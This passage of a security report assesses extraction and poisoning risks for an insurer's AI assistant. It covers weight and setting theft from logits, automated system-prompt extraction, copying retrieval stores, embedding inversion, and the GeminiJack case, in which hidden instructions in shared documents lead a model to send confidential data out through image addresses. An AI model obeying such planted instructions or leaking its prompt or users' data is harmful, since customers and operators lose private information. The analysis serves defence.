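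Publishing a model's weights makes some alterations easier to prepare. An attacker who wants to flip the most damaging bits has to find them first, and can search the public weights on another machine. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the results may not carry over exactly. They probably will carry over if the insurer uses an adapter and keeps the base weights unchanged in memory.

The insurer can also compare its download of the public model with the hash or signature on the developer's own site, instead of trusting the hub. After each fine-tuning run, it can sign the new weights, have every server check the signature before loading them, and reload them regularly to clear any errors from memory. It can also send the live assistant a fixed set of questions every hour, with the temperature at zero, and compare the replies with stored ones. An enlarged weight that ruined the model would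 show up almost at once, though a backdoor probably would not.

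## What can queries alone reveal about parameters, settings and system prompts?

No known method can reconstruct all of a large model's weights just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Researchers have recovered one layer of weights this way, as well as the settings that control how a service selects each word, and they have often recovered system prompts. What an attacker can recover depends largely on what the interface returns besides the reply.

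The insurer's assistant has three kinds of hidden configuration, and they leak in different ways. The architecture and training hyperparameters, such as network width and learning rate, were fixed before release and at most leave patterns in the numbers the model produces. Decoding settings, such as the temperature, control how the service chooses each token from the model's probabilities, so they affect how often each word appears. The model receives the system prompt as text with every question and can repeat it in its answers.

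### How output scores reveal a model's width

Just before it picks a token, a language model has reduced everything it has read to a list of h numbers, the hidden state g. The number h is the model's width. The model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and gets a score for every token:

z = W g

A function called softmax then turns these scores, or logits, into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually far larger than the width. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so each list of 32,000 scores it outputs is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to recover the width of commercial models and, in some cases, W itself.

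A toy model with a five-word vocabulary and a width of two shows how. The second column below is the secret matrix. Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), which are also secret. The attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Word | Row of W | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Scores, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
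| policy | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| pipe | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| floor | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, so the table never has more than two independent columns. The number of independent columns is the table's rank, and it equals the model's width.

With a real model, rounding errors prevent the exact match. The attacker therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into separate patterns and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. In the toy example, the strengths are about 10.9, 3.9 and 0. In a real model, they drop sharply after the h-th, so the attacker looks for the largest drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and their estimate differed from the true value by at most 1 for five of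 them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 and found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The decomposition also gives the matrix, but only as W G, where G is an h × h matrix that the attacker doesn't know. In the toy example, the attacker could take the first two columns of scores as the matrix. The row for "floor" would then be (−1, 2) instead of (1, −1). Paired with suitably changed hidden states, this matrix produces the same scores as the real one, so the attacker can't distinguish them by querying the model. Carlini and colleagues prove that for a normal transformer, the design behind almost all language models, nobody can recover W exactly from its scores.

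### The attack on OpenAI's models

No commercial interface the researchers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word. An attacker could use a large bias B to push any four tokens into the top five, beside the token R that was already the likeliest. If y is a returned log-probability, then for each of the four

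z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

because softmax subtracts the same amount from every score, and it cancels out. By repeating this with other tokens, the attacker could work out the scores that the interface withheld.

OpenAI gave permission for attacks on five of its models and confirmed that the widths were right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
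| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers estimated the last three matrix costs because they chose not to carry out those attacks. They also deleted the weights they had recovered. The matrix is a small part of a model, with about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%, in the largest LLaMA model they tested. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers before it, which are not simple multiplications, and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. But they say that nobody had previously stolen any precise information about a transformer model in public use.

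Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop in singular values somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. But they guessed a width of 4,096, since widths are traditionally powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make the figure too high. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because one of the widths that OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues, 1,536, isn't a power of two, and 4,608, a multiple of 512, falls inside the measured range. Their estimate that the model used about 7 billion parameters per token depends on the same guess.

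### What the interface gives away

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. A provider can remove the bias option, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, refuse requests that use both the bias and log-probabilities, or add noise to the scores. Removing log-probabilities alone is not enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until it becomes the model's first choice and work out the score from the bias required. The best attack without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query with them.

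Finlayson and colleagues also found a shortcut that weakens any defence based on cost. In the toy example, an attacker who has the first two columns needs only two scores from a new prompt. If "yes" scores 4 and "no" scores 3, the new column must be the sum of the first two, so the other scores are 7, 11 and 1. They estimated that the shortcut would cut the calls needed for each full output from 20,000 to 800 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. One person could collect the initial full outputs, which is the expensive part, and publish them for everyone else to use.

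The prices in the table are out of date, because the models are old and the providers have changed the options that the attack used. Interfaces also differ between models, so anyone assessing a service today should check whether it returns log-probabilities, whether it accepts a bias, and whether the bias changes the log-probabilities. The insurer runs its own model and so controls these options, but the serving software may leave them all on by default in the insurer's internal programming interface.

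In the insurer's case, anyone can look up the width in the public base model's files, but the scores could still reveal which public model the insurer started from. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the set of outputs a model can produce is a signature precise enough to distinguish one saved version of a small model from the versions saved just before and after it. If the insurer's fine-tuning left the last layer unchanged, as some adapters do, the assistant's signature would match the public model's, and the attacker would know which model to download and practise on.

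The same method can detect changes to the service. If the scores for a fixed question shift but the signature stays the same, the operator has probably edited the system prompt or retrained only part of the model. Finlayson and colleagues see this as a reason to leave the information available, since customers could detect unannounced updates. They argue that this benefit outweighs the harm because knowing the width doesn't help a competitor copy the model. Carlini and colleagues are more concerned that someone might extend the attack. Neither paper settles this, but a customer who pays for a particular model has a good reason to want the check, while the insurer's policyholders have little use for it.

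### Solving for a training setting

Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, recovered a training hyperparameter, using models much simpler than a language model. Many training programs look for the weights w that minimise

loss(w) + λ × penalty(w)

The loss measures how badly the model fits its training data. The penalty grows with the size of the weights, which makes the model less likely to fit noise in the data. The hyperparameter λ determines how much the penalty counts, and finding a good value can take many training runs.

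At a minimum the gradient is zero, meaning that a tiny change to any weight makes no difference to the total. Someone who knows the data and the finished weights can write down this condition and solve it for λ. In ridge regression, with a single weight w, the training program minimises

Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² + λ w²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

λ = Σ xᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) / w

Suppose a model is trained on two data points, with x = (1, 2) and y = (2, 3), and training produces w = 1. Its predictions are 1 and 2, each too low by 1, so λ = (1 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 1 = 3. A model with many weights gives one equation per weight, but λ is still the only unknown, so the attacker looks for the value that best fits all the equations.

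In tests with regression methods, Wang and Gong estimated λ with relative errors below 0.01%. They also used the method on Amazon's machine-learning service, which hid both the weights and λ. Their aim, as customers, was to avoid paying for Amazon's search for a good λ. They trained a model on 3% of their data, worked out its weights from 200 queries, solved for λ, and used that value to train on all the data. This cost $0.16 instead of $1.02, and the accuracy was within 1% of the full-price model's.

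The method doesn't carry over directly to a large language model. The attacker has to know the training data and the training algorithm, and has to know or be able to work out the weights. An outsider with query access to the insurer's assistant has none of this.

The condition itself also fails, because developers usually stop training a language model well before it reaches an exact minimum, where the gradient would be zero. In the ridge example, if training had stopped at w = 1.01, the formula would give about 2.92 instead of 3. That error is small, but a language model can be much further from a minimum. A competitor would also want other settings more than λ. Wang and Gong note that their method doesn't cover the architecture, the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples per training step), none of which appears in the formula as a λ. An insider with the ticket archive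 and the weights could attempt the calculation, but the settings would probably be in a configuration file stored with the weights.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

Decoding settings are easier to infer because they affect every reply. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, sent the same text to a model thousands of times and counted which token came next. The temperature τ stretches or shrinks the differences between the model's scores. If the model itself gives two tokens the probabilities p₁ and p₂, and they appear in the replies with frequencies q₁ and q₂, then

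τ = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(q₁/q₂)

Suppose the model assigns "yes" twice the probability of "no" after a certain question, but "yes" appears four times as often as "no" in the replies. The temperature is then ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5.

Many services also exclude unlikely tokens. With top-k sampling, the service chooses only among the k most likely tokens, so the attacker can estimate k by counting how many different tokens ever appear. With top-p sampling, it keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then scales those probabilities up to total 1. If a token has a probability of 0.36 in the model but starts 45% of the replies, the group's original probabilities must total 0.36 / 0.45, or 80%. When a service uses both a temperature and top-p, the attacker has to work out the temperature first and correct for it. The formula for τ still holds, because the scaling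 multiplies both frequencies by the same factor.

About 10,000 queries gave a good estimate of the temperature, while 1,000 were too few. For a GPT-3 model set to 0.7, the estimate was 0.701. Finding a top-k setting of 30 took 700 queries and a setting of 100 took 8,000, because the attacker has to keep querying until the rarest permitted token appears. Estimates were less exact when the service used top-k and top-p together, and in one test a k of 40 was estimated as 35. The full attack cost between $0.80 and $40, depending on the version of GPT-3. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) studies the same problem for top-k and top-p.

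Naseh and colleagues tested only systems they had built themselves, and their attack needs the model's probabilities for at least the two most likely tokens. Some interfaces return these. If the interface doesn't, the attacker can use a public copy of the base model to estimate them, which worked when the service had only added a prompt to that model. The insurer has fine-tuned its model, so the public copy's probabilities would differ from the real ones, and the retrieved passages, which the attacker can't see, would increase the difference. Ten thousand identical questions about a burst pipe would also stand out in the logs.

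The settings are probably not worth this much trouble. Naseh and colleagues calculate that a company could spend $63,000 on choosing them, if 20 people each judged 100 paragraphs for each of nine configurations at $3.50 a paragraph. But a rival could instead try a few common values, and many services let customers set the temperature, so there is no secret temperature to steal. For operators that want to hide their settings, the researchers propose a defence that shifts an attacker's estimates of the temperature and p by about 0.1 on average, with little effect on the text.

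### Recovering a system prompt

Extracting a system prompt requires no output probabilities and little mathematics, because the prompt is part of the model's input. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the process with an AI agent that chose among 28 strategies designed by the researchers. Half use a single message and half use a longer conversation. Some put the request in an unusual form that the model's training against disclosure didn't cover, while others use persuasion to exploit the conflict between the model's tendency to help and its instructions. The agent made up to 20 attempts on each model, favouring strategies that had worked and ones it had rarely tried.

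The researchers report success on all 41 commercial models they tested. Models available only through their makers' interfaces took 4.8 conversation turns on average, and models fine-tuned by hobbyists and other outside developers took 1.3. The researchers didn't have the real prompts, so they judged success by whether the extracted prompts agreed with each other. They turned each extracted prompt into an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were, both when the agent repeated a strategy and when it switched to another. An average similarity of at least 0.7 counted as success.

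Agreement is weak evidence, because a model can invent the same plausible prompt several times. Many of the 41 models may have had no system prompt to extract, because the researchers reached them through a programming interface, where the customer normally supplies one. Nearly all the recovered texts contained general principles about being harmless, helpful and honest, which a model could also have learned in training. About a quarter of the models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer, a mistake unlikely to appear in a genuine prompt from a model's real developer. The 100% figure therefore shows that the agent got every model to describe its instructions consistently, but not that the descriptions were true.

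The evidence is much better for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When asked, it disclosed its own system prompt of 6,973 tokens, then helped to extract the prompts of its subagents, the smaller agents to which it delegates work. Zheng and colleagues compared one of these with text that others had recovered by decompiling the installed program, or turning it back into readable code. The two versions had a similarity of 0.94 and gave the same instructions in different words. This confirms the method for one prompt, though a company can't expect a prompt it installs on customers' computers to stay secret.

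An attacker on the insurer's website has no code to decompile, but could run the extracted prompt on the public base model and compare its behavior with the assistant's. A match would suggest that the attacker has the main instructions, even if the wording is wrong. The insurer can test itself far more reliably because it has the original prompt. As with the fine-tuning data, it could plant a canary, such as a rule containing a made-up number, in a test copy of the prompt and check whether queries can extract the number.

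Telling the model to keep its instructions secret helps very little. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four leading models with known prompts. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt by 6.0%. An instruction that also described the types of attack reduced it by 18.4%, which still left most of the content exposed.

### Should the system prompt be a secret?

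Some operators treat the system prompt as confidential because it can take a lot of work to write and because an attacker can learn from it how the assistant makes decisions. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers certain questions in detail once the user has established an educational purpose. An attacker who has read that rule knows to claim such a purpose.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) measured how much knowing the system prompt helps an attacker. Prompt injection against a chatbot succeeded in 13.33% of cases when the attacker didn't have the system prompt. The rate rose to 54.00% with a prompt extracted by a simple method, and to 76.67% with one extracted by the paper's own method. The increase is large, but these figures come from one experimental set-up and may not apply to other services.

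OWASP, by contrast, advises developers in the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control, and to keep passwords, keys and similar data out of it. On this view, a leaked prompt does serious damage only if the developer put something in it that belonged elsewhere.

In the injection experiment, the leak alone made the attack several times as successful. Although this seems at first to contradict OWASP, it also shows that little protection remained once the attacker had read the prompt, which is a good reason not to depend on secrecy. The two sides disagree about whether delaying an attacker is worth the money. Instructions against disclosure worked poorly in the tests, so the insurer would do better to spend the money on limiting the damage after a leak.

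For the insurer, this mostly means moving things out of the prompt. If the prompt includes a rule that the assistant must pass claims above £5,000 to staff, a fraudster who extracts it will claim £4,900 or try to persuade the assistant that the rule doesn't apply. If ordinary software applies the limit, which also helps guard against backdoors, the prompt doesn't need to contain the figure and no conversation can change it. The fraudster could still find the limit by filing claims of different sizes, but each claim would leave a record. The password for the claims database can also stay out of the prompt, because the software can use it without showing it to the model. The instruction never to promise a payout has to stay in the prompt because it concerns what the assistant writes, but it reveals nothing that the insurer couldn't state openly in the policy.

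## What can be read from a retrieval store, or planted in it?

A model can repeat retrieved passages as easily as its system prompt, so moving a secret out of the prompt doesn't protect it if a search then retrieves it. In experiments, attackers who could only send questions have copied most of a small retrieval store. People who can add documents to a store may be able to change the answers others receive.

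### From document to prompt

Before the assistant can search, the insurer's software splits each document into passages, often of a fixed length and with some overlap. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces vectors of 1,536 numbers. The software saves the vectors in an index for quickly finding those closest to a given vector, and usually keeps the text of the passages beside them.

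When a customer asks a question, the same model embeds it. The database then compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The service takes the k passages with the highest scores and pastes them into the prompt. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, k is 2, and the question about the kitchen floor has the vector (0.6, 0.8).

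| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording on water damage | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| A neighbour's schedule, which mentions a burst pipe | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| The customer's own schedule | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Standard wording on car theft | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 |

The neighbour's schedule ranks second, so the model receives it and may quote it. The ranking doesn't depend on who is asking. The insurer's file system records who may open each schedule, but splitting and embedding a schedule doesn't copy those permissions to the index. The program that builds the index usually has permission to read everything. Unless the engineers attach the permissions to every passage and check them at every search, each customer in effect searches with that program's rights. Copied permissions also go out of date, for instance when a customer changes broker and nobody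 updates the index.

The order of filtering and ranking also matters. If the service removes forbidden passages before ranking, the model gets the water-damage wording and the customer's own schedule. If it ranks first and then removes the neighbour's schedule, the model gets only the wording, and the assistant can't tell what this customer's policy covers. Engineers who notice the worse answers may be tempted to loosen the filter.

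### Copying a store through the chat window

An attack of this kind typically sends queries with two parts, which *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) calls the information and the command. The information steers the search towards certain passages, and the command tells the model to reproduce whatever the search found. The command can stay the same throughout, but the information has to keep changing, because an attacker who can't see the store will otherwise keep retrieving the same passages.

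*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for new passages. The program takes a passage it has already recovered and replaces parts of words until the text's embedding has moved away from those of the original and earlier variants. It then sends the altered text as the next query and uses any new passages it recovers as further starting points. It measures these distances with its own embedding model, which differed from the one in every system it attacked.

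The researchers built five systems with 1,000 documents each, then repeated the attack with a moderation model checking both the prompts and the replies.

| Documents in the store | Queries allowed | Recovered | Queries to recover half | Recovered despite moderation | Queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-BioASQ | 2,000 | 69.7% | 997 | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Mini-Wikipedia | 2,000 | 68.5% | 942 | 50.7% | 40.8% |
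| Neural Bridge RAG | 2,000 | 79.3% | 453 | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| TREC-COVID | 1,000 | 92.1% | 219 | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| SciDocs | 1,000 | 96.9% | 208 | 96.3% | 1.2% |

These tests count a document as recovered if its score for overlapping words in the same order is above 0.5 out of 1. That is a looser standard than in the tests of training data, and a recovered schedule could have the wrong sum insured. The tested stores are also small. In the last two tests, the program needed slightly more than one query for each new document. At that rate, copying 50,000 schedules would take over 50,000 queries, which the insurer has a fair chance of noticing. A thief who wants only a few hundred addresses could stop much earlier.

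All five systems used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may not be safer. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, when told to copy retrieved text, reproduced it more faithfully than two small open models did. They attribute this to the commercial models' better instruction following.

The moderation model, Llama Guard 3, did little in three of the five tests, probably because it checks for harmful content and a request to copy a scientific abstract contains none. A classifier that checks queries for attempts to extract documents worked better in the benchmark, blocking most queries from five of the six attacks. It didn't stop the sixth, IKEA, which uses ordinary-looking questions with no command to copy. IKEA gets paraphrases instead of exact text, but a paraphrase can still reveal private details, such as a neighbour's address in a schedule.

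Another defence is to discard passages whose similarity to the query is below a threshold. The benchmark measured how many distinct passages an attack retrieved, as a share of everything it retrieved. A threshold cut this share from 60.9% to 24.0% for the attack that did best without defences. For IKEA it rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, which doesn't necessarily mean that more leaked, since the threshold also reduces the total retrieved. Thresholds of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also made the search miss passages needed to answer genuine questions, so the insurer would have to accept worse answers.

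The storage format also affects how much sensitive information leaks. Some systems convert documents into short statements that link two things, such as a customer and an address. In the benchmark, attackers got more sensitive information per token from these statements than from ordinary passages, and the least from overlapping passages of fixed length.

### Finding out whether a document is in the store

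Membership inference tends to be easier against a retrieval store than against training data, because a retrieved document is in the model's context when it answers, while a ticket in the fine-tuning set changes the weights only very slightly. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes an attack that uses questions the model can answer only if it has the document. Someone with a copy of a repair report can test whether it is in the store by asking the assistant about its details and seeing how often the answers are right.

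The attack used 30 questions and cost less than two cents per document. It identified about twice as many stored documents as earlier attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its questions read like a normal customer's, so simple detectors flagged the earlier attacks' prompts up to 76 times as often.

*Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) describes two attacks on services that retrieve worked examples to show the model how to answer. Both attacks could still work when the attacker had only a paraphrase of an example. A defence that combines answers from several prompts substantially reduced the leakage from one of the attacks.

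### Turning embeddings back into text

Someone who steals the index doesn't need the chat window to get at its contents. *ALGEN* (2025) describes three ways the theft can happen: a user collects too many embeddings through a programming interface, an attacker intercepts an agent's traffic with the database, or an insider misconfigures the database and exposes it. If the index includes the passages, the thief can read them directly. Some companies try to prevent this by giving an outside database provider only the vectors.

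Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed how much text the vectors alone can give away. The attacker has a stolen vector e and can use the embedding model φ that produced it. The aim is to find the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e)

There are far too many texts to try them all, so the researchers trained one model to make a first guess from the vector e and another to correct that guess. The program embeds each guess, compares the result with e, and gives the difference to the correcting model, which rewrites the text.

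They tested this on 32-token Wikipedia passages, embedded with an open model called GTR-base. None of the first guesses was exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidates in each round raised that to 92.0%. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), an independent reproduction, reported a similar word-overlap score after one round of correction, 49.4 against 50.7 in the original.

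Longer passages are harder to reconstruct from their embeddings. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. The reconstructions of the longer texts still contained most of the right words. A name alone may be enough for a privacy breach, and in short extracts from clinical notes, the method recovered 89% of the patients' full names, which were invented for the test, and 26% of the texts exactly.

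Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer commercial models. From text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and the health requests often shared phrases, such as questions about symptoms, which may have made them easier to recover. Insurance schedules also follow a standard form. The study didn't measure how often the attack recovers names or numbers, the parts of a schedule that matter.

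Later attacks need less preparation or less access. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed the need to train a separate pair of models for each embedding model, though the attacker still has to query the model that made the vectors. The attack ran for 30 seconds on each email from the Enron archive. More than 80% of the reconstructions leaked something about the original, according to GPT-4's ratings. One garbled reconstruction still revealed that the recipient had been promoted to managing director.

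Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, turned vectors into text without using the model that produced them. Different embedding models represent the same text with different numbers, but they arrange texts in similar patterns. The researchers trained a program to translate an unknown model's vectors into those of a known model, without examples of the same text embedded by both. The program learned by producing translations that resembled the known model's own vectors and that returned to roughly the same place when translated back. An existing inversion method then turned the translated vectors into text.

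For the best pairs of models, these reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of emails. GPT-4o judged the results for 50 emails, and the reconstructions gave names and subjects, not complete messages. The attack also needs many vectors. In one test, the translation correctly matched 81% of texts when the attacker had 50,000 vectors from the unknown model, but only 1% with 10,000.

A small index protects the insurer less than this suggests, because its policy wordings are public. A thief could embed those wordings with each popular model and look for the same vectors in the stolen index. A match would identify the embedding model, and the thief could then use the stronger attacks. The matching passages would also give the thief pairs of text and vector, which *ALGEN* uses to align an unfamiliar set of embeddings with its own.

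Altering the vectors before storing them has not worked well as a defence. Morris and colleagues found that a little random noise cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and cost only about 2% in search quality. But Zhang and colleagues report that their attack remains effective at the same noise level, 0.01. Another proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number c. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector to length 1, since for any positive c

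c e / |c e| = e / |e|

The insurer should treat a leaked index as if the text itself had leaked. On present evidence, a thief is unlikely to recover a long schedule exactly, but the insurer can't know which names or facts the thief has recovered or could recover with future methods.

### Getting a planted passage into the answer

A planted passage works only if the search retrieves it and it changes the model's answer once it is in the prompt.

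The first can be easy if the attacker can guess the question. In the example above, a text consisting only of the customer's question would have the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a similarity of 1. Adding a false statement lowers the score somewhat, but the score can still be higher than the genuine wording's 0.96. With k set to 2, two such passages would fill both places and the model wouldn't receive the genuine wording. The number of planted passages needed depends on k and on how closely the genuine passages match the question. The size of the store matters much less, since a million more passages about cars wouldn't rank highly for a question about pipes.

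Some attacks don't require guessing the question. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes one that injects a small number of vectors and exploits the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. To see why geometry can help, suppose all vectors have length 1 and two vectors picked at random from the store have an average similarity of 0.25. A vector pointing in the store's average direction then has an average similarity of √0.25, or 0.5, with the others. If customers' questions are spread out like the stored passages, this vector is closer to a typical question than a typical passage is. A passage about the question's topic may still be closer.

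A broker can't easily use this attack, because the broker uploads text and the insurer's own model computes the vector. An intruder who can write to the database could insert the vector directly. Someone who can tamper with the embedding model could train it to give any text containing a certain trigger word a vector of their choice.

How a planted passage meets the second condition depends on whether it contains false information or an instruction. A forged notice that the policy no longer covers burst pipes is false information. The assistant is meant to rely on such notices, so customers might give up valid claims. If the search also retrieves the genuine policy wording, the model's answer could follow either one, so a forger would probably give the notice a later date.

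### Instructions hidden in documents

A planted instruction is a form of prompt injection. The security company Noma found a serious example, GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, which companies use to search their own files. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a survey of threats to businesses that use language models, includes the case.

An outsider can attack through a retrieval store by sharing a document, calendar invitation or email that contains hidden instructions. When an employee later runs an ordinary search, the system retrieves the planted text along with genuine results. The model follows the instructions, searches for confidential material such as budgets, and puts what it finds into the web address of an image in its reply. The image is on the attacker's server, so loading it sends the data there. The employee does not have to open the planted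 document or click on anything.

The attacker has permission only to contribute text but ends up reading files they have no right to open. If the insurer's web page displayed images from any address, an instruction in a dishonest broker's document could send a customer's conversation to the broker.

GeminiJack was a researchers' demonstration, and Intrinsec doesn't count it as a real attack. For hidden instructions in retrieved content, Intrinsec lists three research cases and two real incidents. In one of these incidents, which didn't involve a company's retrieval store, Microsoft found websites whose "summarise" buttons opened an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking it to remember the company behind the site as a trustworthy source. For poisoned knowledge bases, Intrinsec lists two research cases and no real incidents. Such attacks may be rare, but companies may also fail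 to recognise them, because a false policy notice looks much like an employee's mistake.

### Filtering, vetting and separating instructions from data

Per-user filtering at retrieval is the strongest defence against reading through the chat window, because a model can't quote a passage it never receives. If the filter worked correctly, a customer who ran the SNAPRAG program against the insurer's assistant would recover only the public wordings and their own schedule. This protection holds however the model behaves, provided the permissions are correct. An attacker who takes over the account of a claims handler with access to every schedule can still extract them all.

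Some proposed systems build permissions into the embeddings by applying a different transformation for each access policy. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) distinguishes two attacks on this design: trying to recover the original embedding, and learning the transformation well enough to forge a query that the policy accepts. Forging a query doesn't require the original embedding, so a test showing that the embedding can't be recovered doesn't rule out forged queries.

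Filtering also limits the damage from planted text. If a broker's upload is visible only to the customer it concerns, a passage planted in it can affect only that customer's answers. Filtering can't protect that customer, because they are allowed to see the document.

Vetting sources could help there. Intrinsec recommends keeping lists of approved sources and recording where content came from, but it offers this as good practice and gives no measured effect. The insurer could let only its own staff edit the standard wordings, which every customer's search can reach. For brokers' uploads, it could extract the plain text first and have a reviewer read that version, so that the reviewer, like the model, sees any white text on a white page. A reviewer should notice an instruction to an AI system in a list of insured items, but a slightly wrong excess is much harder to spot.

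The service can try to separate instructions from data by marking retrieved passages and telling the model not to obey anything inside them, but the model may still ignore the marking. Qi and colleagues tested a related use of instructions, to prevent extraction. In their tests, telling the model not to reveal private text reduced copying in most attacks but worked less well against IKEA's ordinary questions. Even perfect separation would not stop a false policy notice, because the notice contains no instruction.

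Ordinary software can block the route GeminiJack used to send data out. It can check image addresses, but Noma got around such checks in GrafanaGhost, another attack it demonstrated. The insurer's assistant does not need to show images, so its web page could display every reply as plain text and load nothing from outside.

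## What do user sessions, caches and logs give away?

The insurer can stop its replies from sending data to outside servers, but it still has to protect the conversation about the kitchen floor in as many as seven places, and on its way to and from the customer. The large publicly known leaks of conversations came from databases, storage and shared links that outsiders could open. Attacks on encrypted traffic and shared caches take more skill, and researchers have demonstrated them mainly in controlled tests.

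### Seven copies of one conversation

While the customer is typing, the conversation is in the model's live context, and by the end of the day it may also be in six other places. The times in the table are plausible settings for the insurer, not industry averages.

| Copy | Who can reach it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Live context | The model and the server's administrators | Until the conversation ends |
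| Cache | The serving software, and perhaps other customers indirectly, through timing | Minutes or hours |
| Stored history | The customer, support staff, anyone with the customer's password | Until the customer deletes it |
| Long-term memory, if the assistant has one | The assistant in later conversations | Until someone removes the entry |
| Application log | Engineers, security staff, reviewers | 30 days |
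| Analytics | Product managers, perhaps an outside company | Two years |
| Backups | Storage administrators | One year after each backup |

The customer sees only the stored history, and a "delete" button may remove only that. Access can also be wider than the insurer intends. An engineer who has no permission to open customers' accounts may read their conversations in the application log while looking for a fault. An analytics company may also receive the conversations because a developer attached the full text to a usage report.

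### What encrypted traffic reveals

Most services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, hides the characters but not how many there are. With the ciphers that services normally use,

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Suppose the assistant replies "Your policy covers the floor." and sends each token in its own message, with 120 bytes of fixed material. An observer sees messages of 124, 127, 127, 124, 126 and 121 bytes and subtracts 120 from each to get token lengths of 4, 7, 7, 4, 6 and 1, counting a space as part of the word after it. Some services resend the whole reply so far with every new token, but an observer can get the same lengths by subtracting each message's size from the next one's.

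Many sentences fit any list of lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, which can be completed grammatically in nearly 800,000 ways. They therefore trained a language model to turn lengths into likely sentences, using each reconstructed sentence as context for the next. They also trained it on sample replies from the assistant under attack, because assistants tend to open with stock phrases.

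On 10,000 replies from GPT-4, the method identified the topic of the first segment, usually a sentence, in 53% of cases and reconstructed the segment very closely in 27%. Over whole replies, the success rate was 38%. The standard for a correct topic was loose. One reconstruction counted as a success although it said alcohol was harming the user's sleep patterns and the real reply was about the liver. On traffic captured from four services run by OpenAI and Microsoft, the success rate for first segments ranged from 18% to 53%.

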